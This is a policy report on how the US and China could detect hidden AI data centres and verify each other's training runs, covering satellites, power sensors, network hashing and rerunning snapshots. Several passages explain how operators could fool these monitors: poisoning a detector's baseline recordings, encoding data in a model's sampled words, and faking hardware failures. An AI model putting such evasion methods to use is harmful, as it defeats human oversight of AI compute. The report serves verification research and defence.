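A site with 10,000 H100s would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, roughly the size of a supermarket, but it would need as much cooling as a much larger building. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of tall cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to investigate.

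A site with 1,000 H100s has no cooling towers. It uses air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or a concrete pad, and hotels and hospitals use the same models. About 3% of American commercial buildings, or well over 100,000, have central chillers. A site with 100 H100s fits inside a 12-metre shipping container and uses air-conditioning units like those on 43% of commercial buildings.

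The claim that satellite images can reveal data centres as small as about 10 MW rests on one test. In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer published a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program detected every facility above 10 MW in the sample but missed the four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are weak evidence, because a program that could recognise half of all small data centres would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true detection limit could be anywhere in that range, or roughly 3,200 to 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

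The counts of data centres are uncertain too. They come from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who had 70% confidence in the range of 335 to 1,325. They thought the range was probably too low because it left out many Chinese sites and companies' private data centres. The study also predates most of the current building boom, so inspectors would start with a longer list than the table suggests.

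### Searching a whole country

A data centre is easier to recognise in a photograph than to find in the first place. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are good for following construction at a known site but poorly suited to finding sites from scratch. Epoch AI starts its searches with news, rumours and existing databases, and says some data centres will be too obscure to appear in any of them. In a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it adds that many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. An older Epoch AI dataset of chip clusters had particularly poor coverage of Chinese companies.

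For a government, false alarms would be a bigger problem than the cost of satellite images. If a program checked five million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, somebody would have to investigate 5,000 false alarms. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, so one set covering all of China would cost at least $144 million, and the major powers have their own satellites.

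Satellite images reveal more about a data centre during construction than after it is finished. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. But a satellite image from earlier that month showed builders still laying the foundations, and the frame did not look close to finished until August. Images of the foundations may also show how many rows of servers the building will hold. A country that finished its hidden site before the treaty began would avoid most of this scrutiny, though older images of the construction might still exist.

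Images are less useful for estimating how much computing a site can do. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling units puts Colossus at about 200 to 500 MW, while its published capacity is 300 MW. With an error that large, inspectors could miss a second data centre's worth of chips on a declared site.

### Electricity, heat and informants

Electricity records offer a separate check. A data centre's demand is high and steady, while most businesses use much less power at night. A utility would certainly notice a new customer drawing 10 MW, but might not know what the customer was doing, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run day and night. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. The records would be most useful together with satellite images, because a building that looks ordinary may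 use far more power than its appearance suggests.

A cheating government could order its utilities to falsify the records, or generate the power on site. But generating power on site can make a data centre easier to see from above. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre showed 35 gas turbines, although the company had been offered permits for only 15.

Satellites can also measure heat. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. In December 2025, the British satellite company SatVu released a thermal image of a data centre in Texas that was detailed enough to show activity in the cooling systems and substations (SatVu, 2025). The owner was a bitcoin-mining company, and the method is limited because bitcoin mines and AI data centres both produce a lot of heat.

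Intercepting communications would reveal little about a single site. The chips exchange huge amounts of data during training, but that traffic stays inside the building, and the operator can disconnect the cluster from the internet. Seismic sensors can pick up vibration from pumps and fans, even underground, but only if someone places them nearby. Koopmanschap and Barten regard these sensors as a way to confirm a suspicion rather than to search for sites.

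Informants could identify a site that no sensor can distinguish from its neighbours, and rewards might encourage them, but fewer people know about a small site. Suppose each person who knew had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one would report it that year is over 99% with 500 such people, but 18% with 20. The real chance would be much lower if the government chose loyal staff and threatened their families, and higher if staff could leave the country.

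Suppliers may know about an undeclared data centre without being part of any effort to hide it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal the site. This would work best for large orders of equipment that few other buildings use, because an inspector could not identify a data centre from a small order of common equipment, such as two air-conditioning units.

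### When the owner is trying to hide it

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, but a state violating the treaty probably would. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge this limitation. If a state deliberately concealed its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult. They also say that researchers have barely studied what a determined state could conceal.

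Of the hiding places that Teague and colleagues compared, the easiest is an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and staff attract little attention. An underground site takes more work, but the builders could disguise the excavation as mining and generate their own power. According to Scher and Thiergart, intelligence agencies already have ways to detect underground construction, but these are probably more useful for checking a suspicious site than for searching a whole country.

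The sea floor is the least practical of these options. Cold water would solve the cooling problem, and the heat from a deep site would usually be too diffuse for a satellite to detect. But large clusters need constant repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days, it had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have about one every half hour, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule to clean a connector. The site would also need a power cable that perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay, and other governments could track those ships.

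A declared data centre might be a better hiding place than any of these, because people already expect it to use a lot of power and cooling. A secret room with 1,000 H100s would add only about 1% to the demand of a 100 MW site. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors compare a data centre with its design documents, as international nuclear inspectors do with nuclear facilities. Inspectors could measure the rooms and follow the power cables, which they could not do at a building they didn't know about.

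### Which hidden sites would matter?

A hidden site is a serious problem only if it can finish a forbidden training run quickly enough to be useful. The table uses the same assumptions as before, 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
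| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years | 800 years |

If a treaty banned only training above 10^27 FLOP, as *A Narrow Path* proposes, a hidden site of 10,000 H100s would hardly matter. Satellites would probably be enough to enforce that limit against anyone who made no effort to hide. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the same site could break it in under a year. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, which even the shipping container could reach in ten months. Satellites and power records are almost useless for finding the smallest sites that could break that ban, so enforcing it would depend far more on accounting for the chips.

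Breaking a low limit isn't necessarily dangerous, though. Anyone can already download models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, so a country that spent ten months secretly training another would gain very little today. Scher and colleagues set the limit low partly because they expect a training run of that size to produce a much more capable model in future.

### Better algorithms and better chips

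If better algorithms cut the compute needed to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a model that takes 29,000 H100s a hundred days to train today would need about 9,700 after one year, 1,100 after three and 120 after five. Training it today requires a site that satellites could easily recognise, but within five years the chips would need little more space than one shipping container.

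Newer chips also make the search harder, because they do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW. Epoch AI expects it to have 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. A 10 MW site with the same mix of chips would then hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 8,400 now. Satellites detect cooling equipment rather than chips, so the amount of computing that fits below their detection limit will keep growing for anyone who can still get new chips without declaring them.

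A treaty could also encourage developers to search for better algorithms. In testimony to the House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that Chinese developers had turned to algorithms and engineering because they were short of compute. A limit on compute would give every developer the same reason.

Some evidence suggests that small clusters benefit less from algorithmic progress than the headline figures imply. An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and reviewed other research for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Much of the rest came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which has a greater advantage in larger training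 runs. If future improvements follow the same pattern, a hidden site with 100 chips would gain much less from them than a large developer would.

That is reassuring, but the period they studied ended before developers began training models to reason at length, and one unusual discovery could break the pattern. In *AI 2040* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project imagine the United States and China agreeing to slow AI down, and commenters on the scenario disagree about the same question. One expects researchers to find and publish a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict such research. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale.

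Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, accepts that this kind of treaty will eventually stop working as technology progresses. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he argues that governments that distrust each other can no longer verify a deal once a university's computers can train a dangerous model. He would therefore use the treaty to gain a decade or two for research on making AI safe. On this view, the treaty doesn't have to be enforceable forever, but it can succeed only if that research succeeds in time.

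### Training spread over many sites

A country could also split its hidden chips among many small buildings. Ordinary training makes this difficult because the chips have to share their results every few seconds. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a long time before the sites combine their changes. With a model of 500 billion parameters, each exchange might involve about a terabyte of data, which takes 13 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit connection. If the sites exchanged data every ten hours, they would lose only about 2% of their time.

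Memory sets a lower limit on the size of each site. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a full copy of this model would need eight terabytes, which is all the fast memory of 100 H100s. A site would need more than 100 chips to do any useful work on this model, although a smaller model would fit.

Nobody has trained a frontier model this way over the internet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful decentralised run had reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale by July 2026, and that it still used advanced AI chips. The essay also cites an estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5% to 10% of the world's phones and computers, which no government could organise in secret.

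Whether 0.1% is small depends on the treaty's thresholds. Measured against Grok 4, 0.1% is about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is fifty times the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring and half its threshold for a ban. Good private connections between a few large sites would also make distributed training much easier than it is over the public internet. China opened a research network linking 40 cities in December 2025, and Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* repeats a claim that the network reaches 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. Introl sells data-centre services, and its article is weak evidence that the network could train a frontier model.

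Each extra site increases the chance of detection. A run of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days would need about 29 sites of 1,000 H100s. If inspectors had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, they would have a 77% chance of finding at least one. The sites would also have to exchange data regularly, giving intelligence agencies traffic to look for that a single site would not produce. Encryption would hide the contents of that traffic, but agencies could still see terabyte-sized transfers between 29 buildings disguised as warehouses.

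### How many chips could be missing?

No hidden cluster can contain more chips than are missing from the records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the owners of roughly one million chips to remain unknown, and they use that number as an approximate upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. A million H100s would need about 1,000 MW, so hiding them all in one place would be extremely difficult. Working together, that many H100s could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a month.

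This limit is less secure than it looks, because a known owner might still not declare its chips. A government could take chips from a well-known company just before signing. Nvidia miscounted the chips held by Megaspeed, a known owner. Smuggled chips alone might exceed the limit, although the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is 660,000 H100-equivalents. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found restricted Nvidia chips still reaching China in September 2026, some through universities.

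The AI Futures Project is more optimistic, estimating that if China began diverting chips a year before a deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, according to a passage quoted under *Additional research for Plan A* (2026). That would be 20,000 to 280,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its side competently, and the project says its team disagreed about hidden programmes and remains very uncertain.

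Tracking new chips would stop the hidden stock from growing, so a million hidden chips would become a smaller share of the world's compute over time. They are equal to about 5% of all the compute sold by the end of 2025, but if that total kept tripling every year, their share would be under 2% a year later and about 0.6% the year after that. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, developers have kept using each generation of chips for frontier training for about four years.

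Old chips don't get slower, however. They fall behind only because other developers buy better ones, and a strict treaty might stop those developers from using the better ones for training. The AI Futures Project would therefore let declared compute grow while heavily restricting new algorithms, since a hidden project might copy an algorithm but couldn't copy a chip. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that the extra hardware would be "dry tinder", because governments could quickly use it to race if the treaty collapsed. Under the MIRI draft, extra declared chips would not reduce the danger in the same way, because they could not lawfully train a model above 10^24 FLOP. A hidden data centre with 10,000 H100s could exceed that limit in three days, however old the chips were.

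## Could the United States and China check each other's training runs?

Even if the United States and China declared all their data centres, each would still want to know what the other was doing inside them. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines an agreement under which each country would have to announce any training run above a set amount of compute before it began, and monitors would follow the run. Neither country would have to stop or slow its training, so the main benefit would be to warn each country roughly what the other was building, and when.

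### Why either side would sign

A government that can't see what its rival is training may feel it has to prepare for the worst, perhaps with an expensive emergency programme. Daley thinks both countries might agree to warn each other if they would lose more from such programmes than they could gain from secrecy. They would also have to doubt that a small lead could last. If a lead of a few months could become a permanent monopoly on the most powerful AI, the country ahead would lose by giving warning, so only the country behind would want the agreement.

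President Trump doesn't seem to want to share much. In September 2026 he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead of China, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as adding, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A president less sure of the lead might value a warning more, especially since American companies could keep training.

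### Why each side's own records aren't enough

Under Daley's scheme, national laws would require laboratories, cloud providers and owners of large clusters to keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A jointly run secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access when the two didn't match. But the records would come from companies that answer to the government being checked. Either government could tell a cloud provider to omit a military customer from its records, tell customs officers to ignore a shipment, or pick a lenient auditor. Without an independent check, even honest records would be weak evidence of compliance.

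An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't have to. China would have its own doubts, because American AI laws and bills largely leave out military and intelligence work.

Chinese cloud providers already have some customer-identification duties. China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to obtain users' real identities for services such as network access, keep network logs for at least six months, and help the police and security agencies. These provisions set no compute threshold and give foreign inspectors no access.

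China also has what the Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including compulsory registration and testing of models. However, its 2023 rules on generative AI apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they would not cover a model that a company trained for internal use. The officials and companies involved would be useful in a declaration system, but the two countries would still need a new rule about training.

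American export law gives BIS little information about chips that Chinese companies make and sell at home. Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, but 4% of every 10 million H100-equivalents that Nvidia makes is 400,000, enough for almost fourteen simultaneous hundred-day runs of 10^26 FLOP. American inspectors would need to visit Huawei's factories and to check chips without relying on security features designed by Nvidia. Koopmanschap and Barten think external sensors might make such checks possible for chips without suitable built-in security, but they leave open whether the sensors would work in every case.

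### Counting, filming and slowing the connections

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on network cables, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually verify compliance on its own, so a country that cheated would have to defeat several at once. They consider only projects that use thousands of chips for months, so their analysis fits Daley's agreement much better than one with a very low limit, like MIRI's.

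The simplest approach is for inspectors to count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. Scher and Thiergart think inspections of this kind could start immediately if governments allowed access. But a chip looks the same whatever it is running. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that even an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is computing without special tools.

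One option is to make large training runs impractical on chips meant for serving users. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. A model's answers are short text, so they fit through a slow connection. But a training run across groups would have to exchange about a terabyte of data at a time, and each exchange would take about nine days at 10 megabits a second.

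A single group of 128 H100s would take more than 60 years to complete 10^26 FLOP, so the groups would have to work together to break a limit of that size. Scher and Thiergart believe that small changes to existing equipment would be enough to keep the connections between groups slow. Better compression of the exchanged data would weaken this restriction. The restriction would also do little to enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which one group could reach in under eight months, and it couldn't apply to chips a country was using for a declared training run.

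### Reading the power supply

A chip's power use changes with its work, and an inspector can measure that power use from outside. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detection program using only recordings of permitted work, when the chip was either idle or running a finished model, so that the program would flag anything that looked different.

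Kimpson's program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it found all 188 short training sessions hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. Other researchers had trained their programs on examples of both permitted and forbidden work, and in one of those studies detection fell to 43% when the forbidden work was disguised in a way the program hadn't seen. Kimpson's method avoids this weakness because nobody has to guess the disguise in advance.

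An operator could still sabotage the recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm level using about 28 minutes of these recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to them made the program miss all of one kind of hidden training, in which the chip trained a model while also serving users. Ordinary training still set off the alarm almost every time, so a simple test of the equipment would not have exposed the sabotage. Inspectors would have to control what the chips were doing during the recordings.

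The experiment used one chip and a tiny model, far from the scale of a frontier data centre, and the operator didn't adjust the disguises to evade the monitor. The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. If that rate held for every chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once.

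Daley's agreement would be harder to check this way, because it allows declared training. Kimpson treated all training as forbidden, so the results don't show whether a power sensor could tell a declared run from one the operator had secretly substituted for it.

### Watching what leaves the building

A secretly trained model is much less useful if nobody can get it out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a device on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. The device would calculate a hash of everything that passes through, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the developer would keep the data.

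Later, the inspectors would choose some hashes at random and require the developer to produce the matching data inside a secure facility. If the developer had misreported one record in a thousand, checking 3,200 records would give the inspectors a 96% chance of finding at least one false one.

Neither country would have to trust the other's electronics. Optical splitters would give each side its own copy of the signals, so the developer could confirm that inspectors were receiving only hashes. When the device needed random numbers, each side would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

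The largest remaining gap is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers to users. Language models choose some words partly at random, and the operator could steer those choices to encode the data. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 busy chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Stricter checks that the answers are exactly reproducible might close most of this gap.

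A secret model could also be useful without leaving the building. Its operators might want only a short answer from it, such as a description of a flaw in another country's software. They could send out about 1,000 bits a day, roughly one long sentence, by faking hardware failures at chosen moments. No one has built the full device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a few engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months.

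### Rerunning samples of the work

Inspectors could check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. During training, the developer would regularly save a snapshot of the model and record which data it was trained on next. Inspectors would pick a snapshot, repeat the training on the recorded data, and see whether they arrived at the next snapshot.

Suppose a developer saved 10,000 evenly spaced snapshots during a run of 10^26 FLOP. Repeating the work in one interval between consecutive snapshots would take 1,000 H100s about seven hours. If the developer had faked 10% of the intervals, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including a fake one, and repeating the work in all 30 would take about nine days. But inspectors could easily miss a developer that faked only a few intervals. Ansari says such methods still need research and development.

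Repeating the work requires the developer's code, data and model, which neither country wants the other to see. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest doing it in a data centre that both countries trust, though they call building one "a tall order". The two governments would have to guard it together and examine all its equipment. Different hardware can round numbers slightly differently, which can change the results, so the site would probably need Huawei chips to check models trained on Huawei chips. American inspectors would then have to make sure they could trust those chips.

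*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes that the secure site release only results in an agreed format. An inspector might learn only that a sample matched its declaration. Mathematical proofs could eventually replace the site, and an early version exists for finished models. Anthropic and its partners have published FlashProve, a program that can prove which model wrote a particular reply. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), making the proof takes about 72 times as much chip time as writing the reply. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the chip time needed to serve users. Such proofs could help confirm that some chips were serving users, but they don't prove anything about training.

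All these checks leave some margin of error. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) argues that if companies logged every chip-hour by purpose and faced demanding audits, the error could be held to about 6% even when companies tried to cheat. For a company with a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough for two secret runs of 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. A declaration threshold of 10^27 FLOP would be much safer with the same error, because those chips would need more than a year to reach it.

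### What could be ready, and when

| Method | What inspectors could confirm | What else they might learn | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and cameras | The declared chips are still there | The size and layout of the site | Usable now, with access |
| Slow connections between groups | Chips can't easily join a large run | How the owner connects the chips | Small changes to existing equipment |
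| Power sensors | Chips are doing the permitted kind of work | When chips are busy, idle or broken | Tested on one chip |
| Network devices | Outgoing data matches the declared work | The volume and timing of traffic | Designed but not built |
| Rerunning samples | Parts of a declared run are genuine | Code, data and models, if security fails | Needs research and a trusted site |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know about violations | Potentially anything staff know | Usable with little preparation |

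Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that researchers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, Ansari still listed such devices as needing research.

People disagree about how much the delay matters. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside a company's staff, with access to its equipment and records, could already make an unapproved run extremely hard to hide. *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a 2026 survey by David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training today would probably mean switching data centres off, because the tools that would let them keep running aren't ready.

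Both could be right, because they describe different agreements. Under a pause, an inspector can check that a data centre is off by reading its electricity meter. Daley's agreement would let the data centre continue training, so inspectors would have to tell one training run from another. It would require much less of the two countries than a pause would, but it is harder to verify.

### More assurance means more exposure

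Inspectors would learn things unrelated to the agreement. A record of chip use shows how reliable a country's data centres are and how quickly it could turn them to military work. Combined with satellite images, hiring and published research, it might also show when a laboratory expects to finish its next model. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this as a general problem in arms control, because states need to see enough to trust an agreement, but the same information can help an adversary.

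Some weapons are easier than others to monitor without exposing secrets. A missile silo is large and fixed, and has no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may expose the trade secrets of the factory around it. Data centres are as conspicuous as silos because they are big and use a lot of power, but inspecting the work inside raises the same problem as inspecting a fermenter, since one building may handle online shopping, scientific research and intelligence work.

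Daley's main argument is that efforts to solve one of these problems can make another worse. A country that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country will then demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. Better AI could speed up this cycle by helping inspectors both detect cheating and extract secrets from the same data.

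The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar argument in 1963, when they were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometer readings weren't always enough to distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed on-site inspections. Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. The right number depended on how much uncertainty and potential spying each government would accept, which scientists couldn't decide for them. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year didn't ban underground tests.

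Opponents of a test ban also drew on real technical doubts. They pointed out that setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity muffles the shock, while supporters pointed out that digging a big enough cavity in secret would be difficult. Daley expects the same argument over compute, with some people treating every imaginable way to cheat as proof that the agreement can't work.

Daley wants monitoring to be "filterable", meaning that inspectors can get the answer they need without learning other secrets, and the inspected country can check what they collected and kept. The network device comes closest to this, because the inspected country can see every hash that inspectors receive. Researchers have also measured and reduced leaks in six small verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown filterable monitoring can work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

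Testing the equipment together before negotiations begin might help. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Another international group of scientists spent two decades developing ideas later used in the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban. AI is changing too quickly for a similar schedule, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests that could start separately or unofficially in each country.

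### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can teach

Nuclear inspections are the usual model for an AI treaty, but *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) warns that people often confuse two kinds. In one kind, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert material from civilian nuclear power to weapons. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month. An AI agreement could have a similar target, such as detecting an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP within two weeks of its start, when a hundred-day run would still be mostly unfinished.

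An important weakness of the IAEA comparison is that the agency has never monitored the United States or China as strictly as an AI treaty would require. Both are recognised nuclear-weapon states, so they choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection.

Arms control between rivals is a closer precedent for what the United States and China would need. After the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, about thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recount in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that the inspections lasted thirteen years, which suggests that rivals can tolerate very intrusive checks. But the inspectors were looking for a missile of known size, and a training run has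 no physical form to look for.

Staffing would also be harder. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international weapons inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector good enough to recognise a disguised training run could probably earn several times as much by working for the company under inspection.

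Koopmanschap and Barten found challenge inspections in six of the eight proposals they compared. No government requested one during the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is a discouraging precedent. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that countries rarely make such requests when the suspect has a powerful protector. The United States and China are powerful enough to discourage requests without a protector.

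Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose automatic inspections. A monitoring network would combine data on electricity, chip exports and cloud use, and a large enough anomaly would trigger an inspection without any government having to make an accusation. This would also remove the veto that the MIRI draft gives each country over inspections of its own territory.

The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as an anomaly. If a false alarm from one chip were enough to trigger an inspection, inspections would be constant. A more sensible trigger might require unexplained activity on several thousand chips for a week, which would still leave about 93 days of a 100-day run in which to inspect. This could work well for large declared sites, but each government would have to give up the power to refuse inspections it didn't want.

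### Do export controls help or get in the way?

American controls on chips for China could supply parts of a verification system. The November 2026 rule already requires chip sellers to collect information about their customers' customers, and the Chip Security Act could add location checks and a register. Scher and Thiergart also argue that export controls keep compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to cooperate with monitoring. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) proposes extending the American lead to gain influence in negotiations, as well as speeding up work on verification technology.

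Critics of this approach can point to China's reaction. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes Chinese scepticism about Western verification technology after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely. Chinese officials who have watched the United States use customer records to block sales might reasonably suspect that it would use inspectors' reports the same way. Earlier talks on a verification system for biological weapons failed partly because of disputes over export controls. American export controls on chips also push Chinese developers towards domestic chips, which American suppliers can't track.

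The technical work would probably carry over to a treaty better than the institutions. A method for locating a chip works whoever runs it, but China is unlikely to accept a register controlled by BIS. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that reliable checks on how chips are used could replace blanket bans on selling them to particular countries. China would get more chips in exchange for admitting inspectors. Export controls would then give the United States bargaining power, but only if it was willing to relax them. A government that cares most about preserving its lead might refuse.

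### What the two governments have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another meeting due by November. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China gave a similar account. Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", and neither government announced any requirement to declare training runs, count chips or admit inspectors.

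The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this promise appeared in no written statement after the talks. None of these commitments provides for verification, and a promise about military decisions would be especially hard to check.

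The incident channel could still be a start. Either government could use it to voluntarily announce a large training run, and the other could check the announcement against its own intelligence. Over several runs, each would learn whether the other's announcements were accurate, without letting anyone into a data centre. This would be far weaker than Daley's agreement, because silence wouldn't prove that no run was under way.

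A formal treaty would also need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the security firm Gladstone AI, considers this reason enough to rule a treaty out. In the interview *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* (Shapira), he predicts that a deadly AI accident will push the two presidents into an emergency deal, and says that today's technology couldn't confirm that China had stopped. In that case, negotiators would have only the tools that had already been built and tested. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) similarly argues that investing in verification now can affect which agreements are politically possible later.
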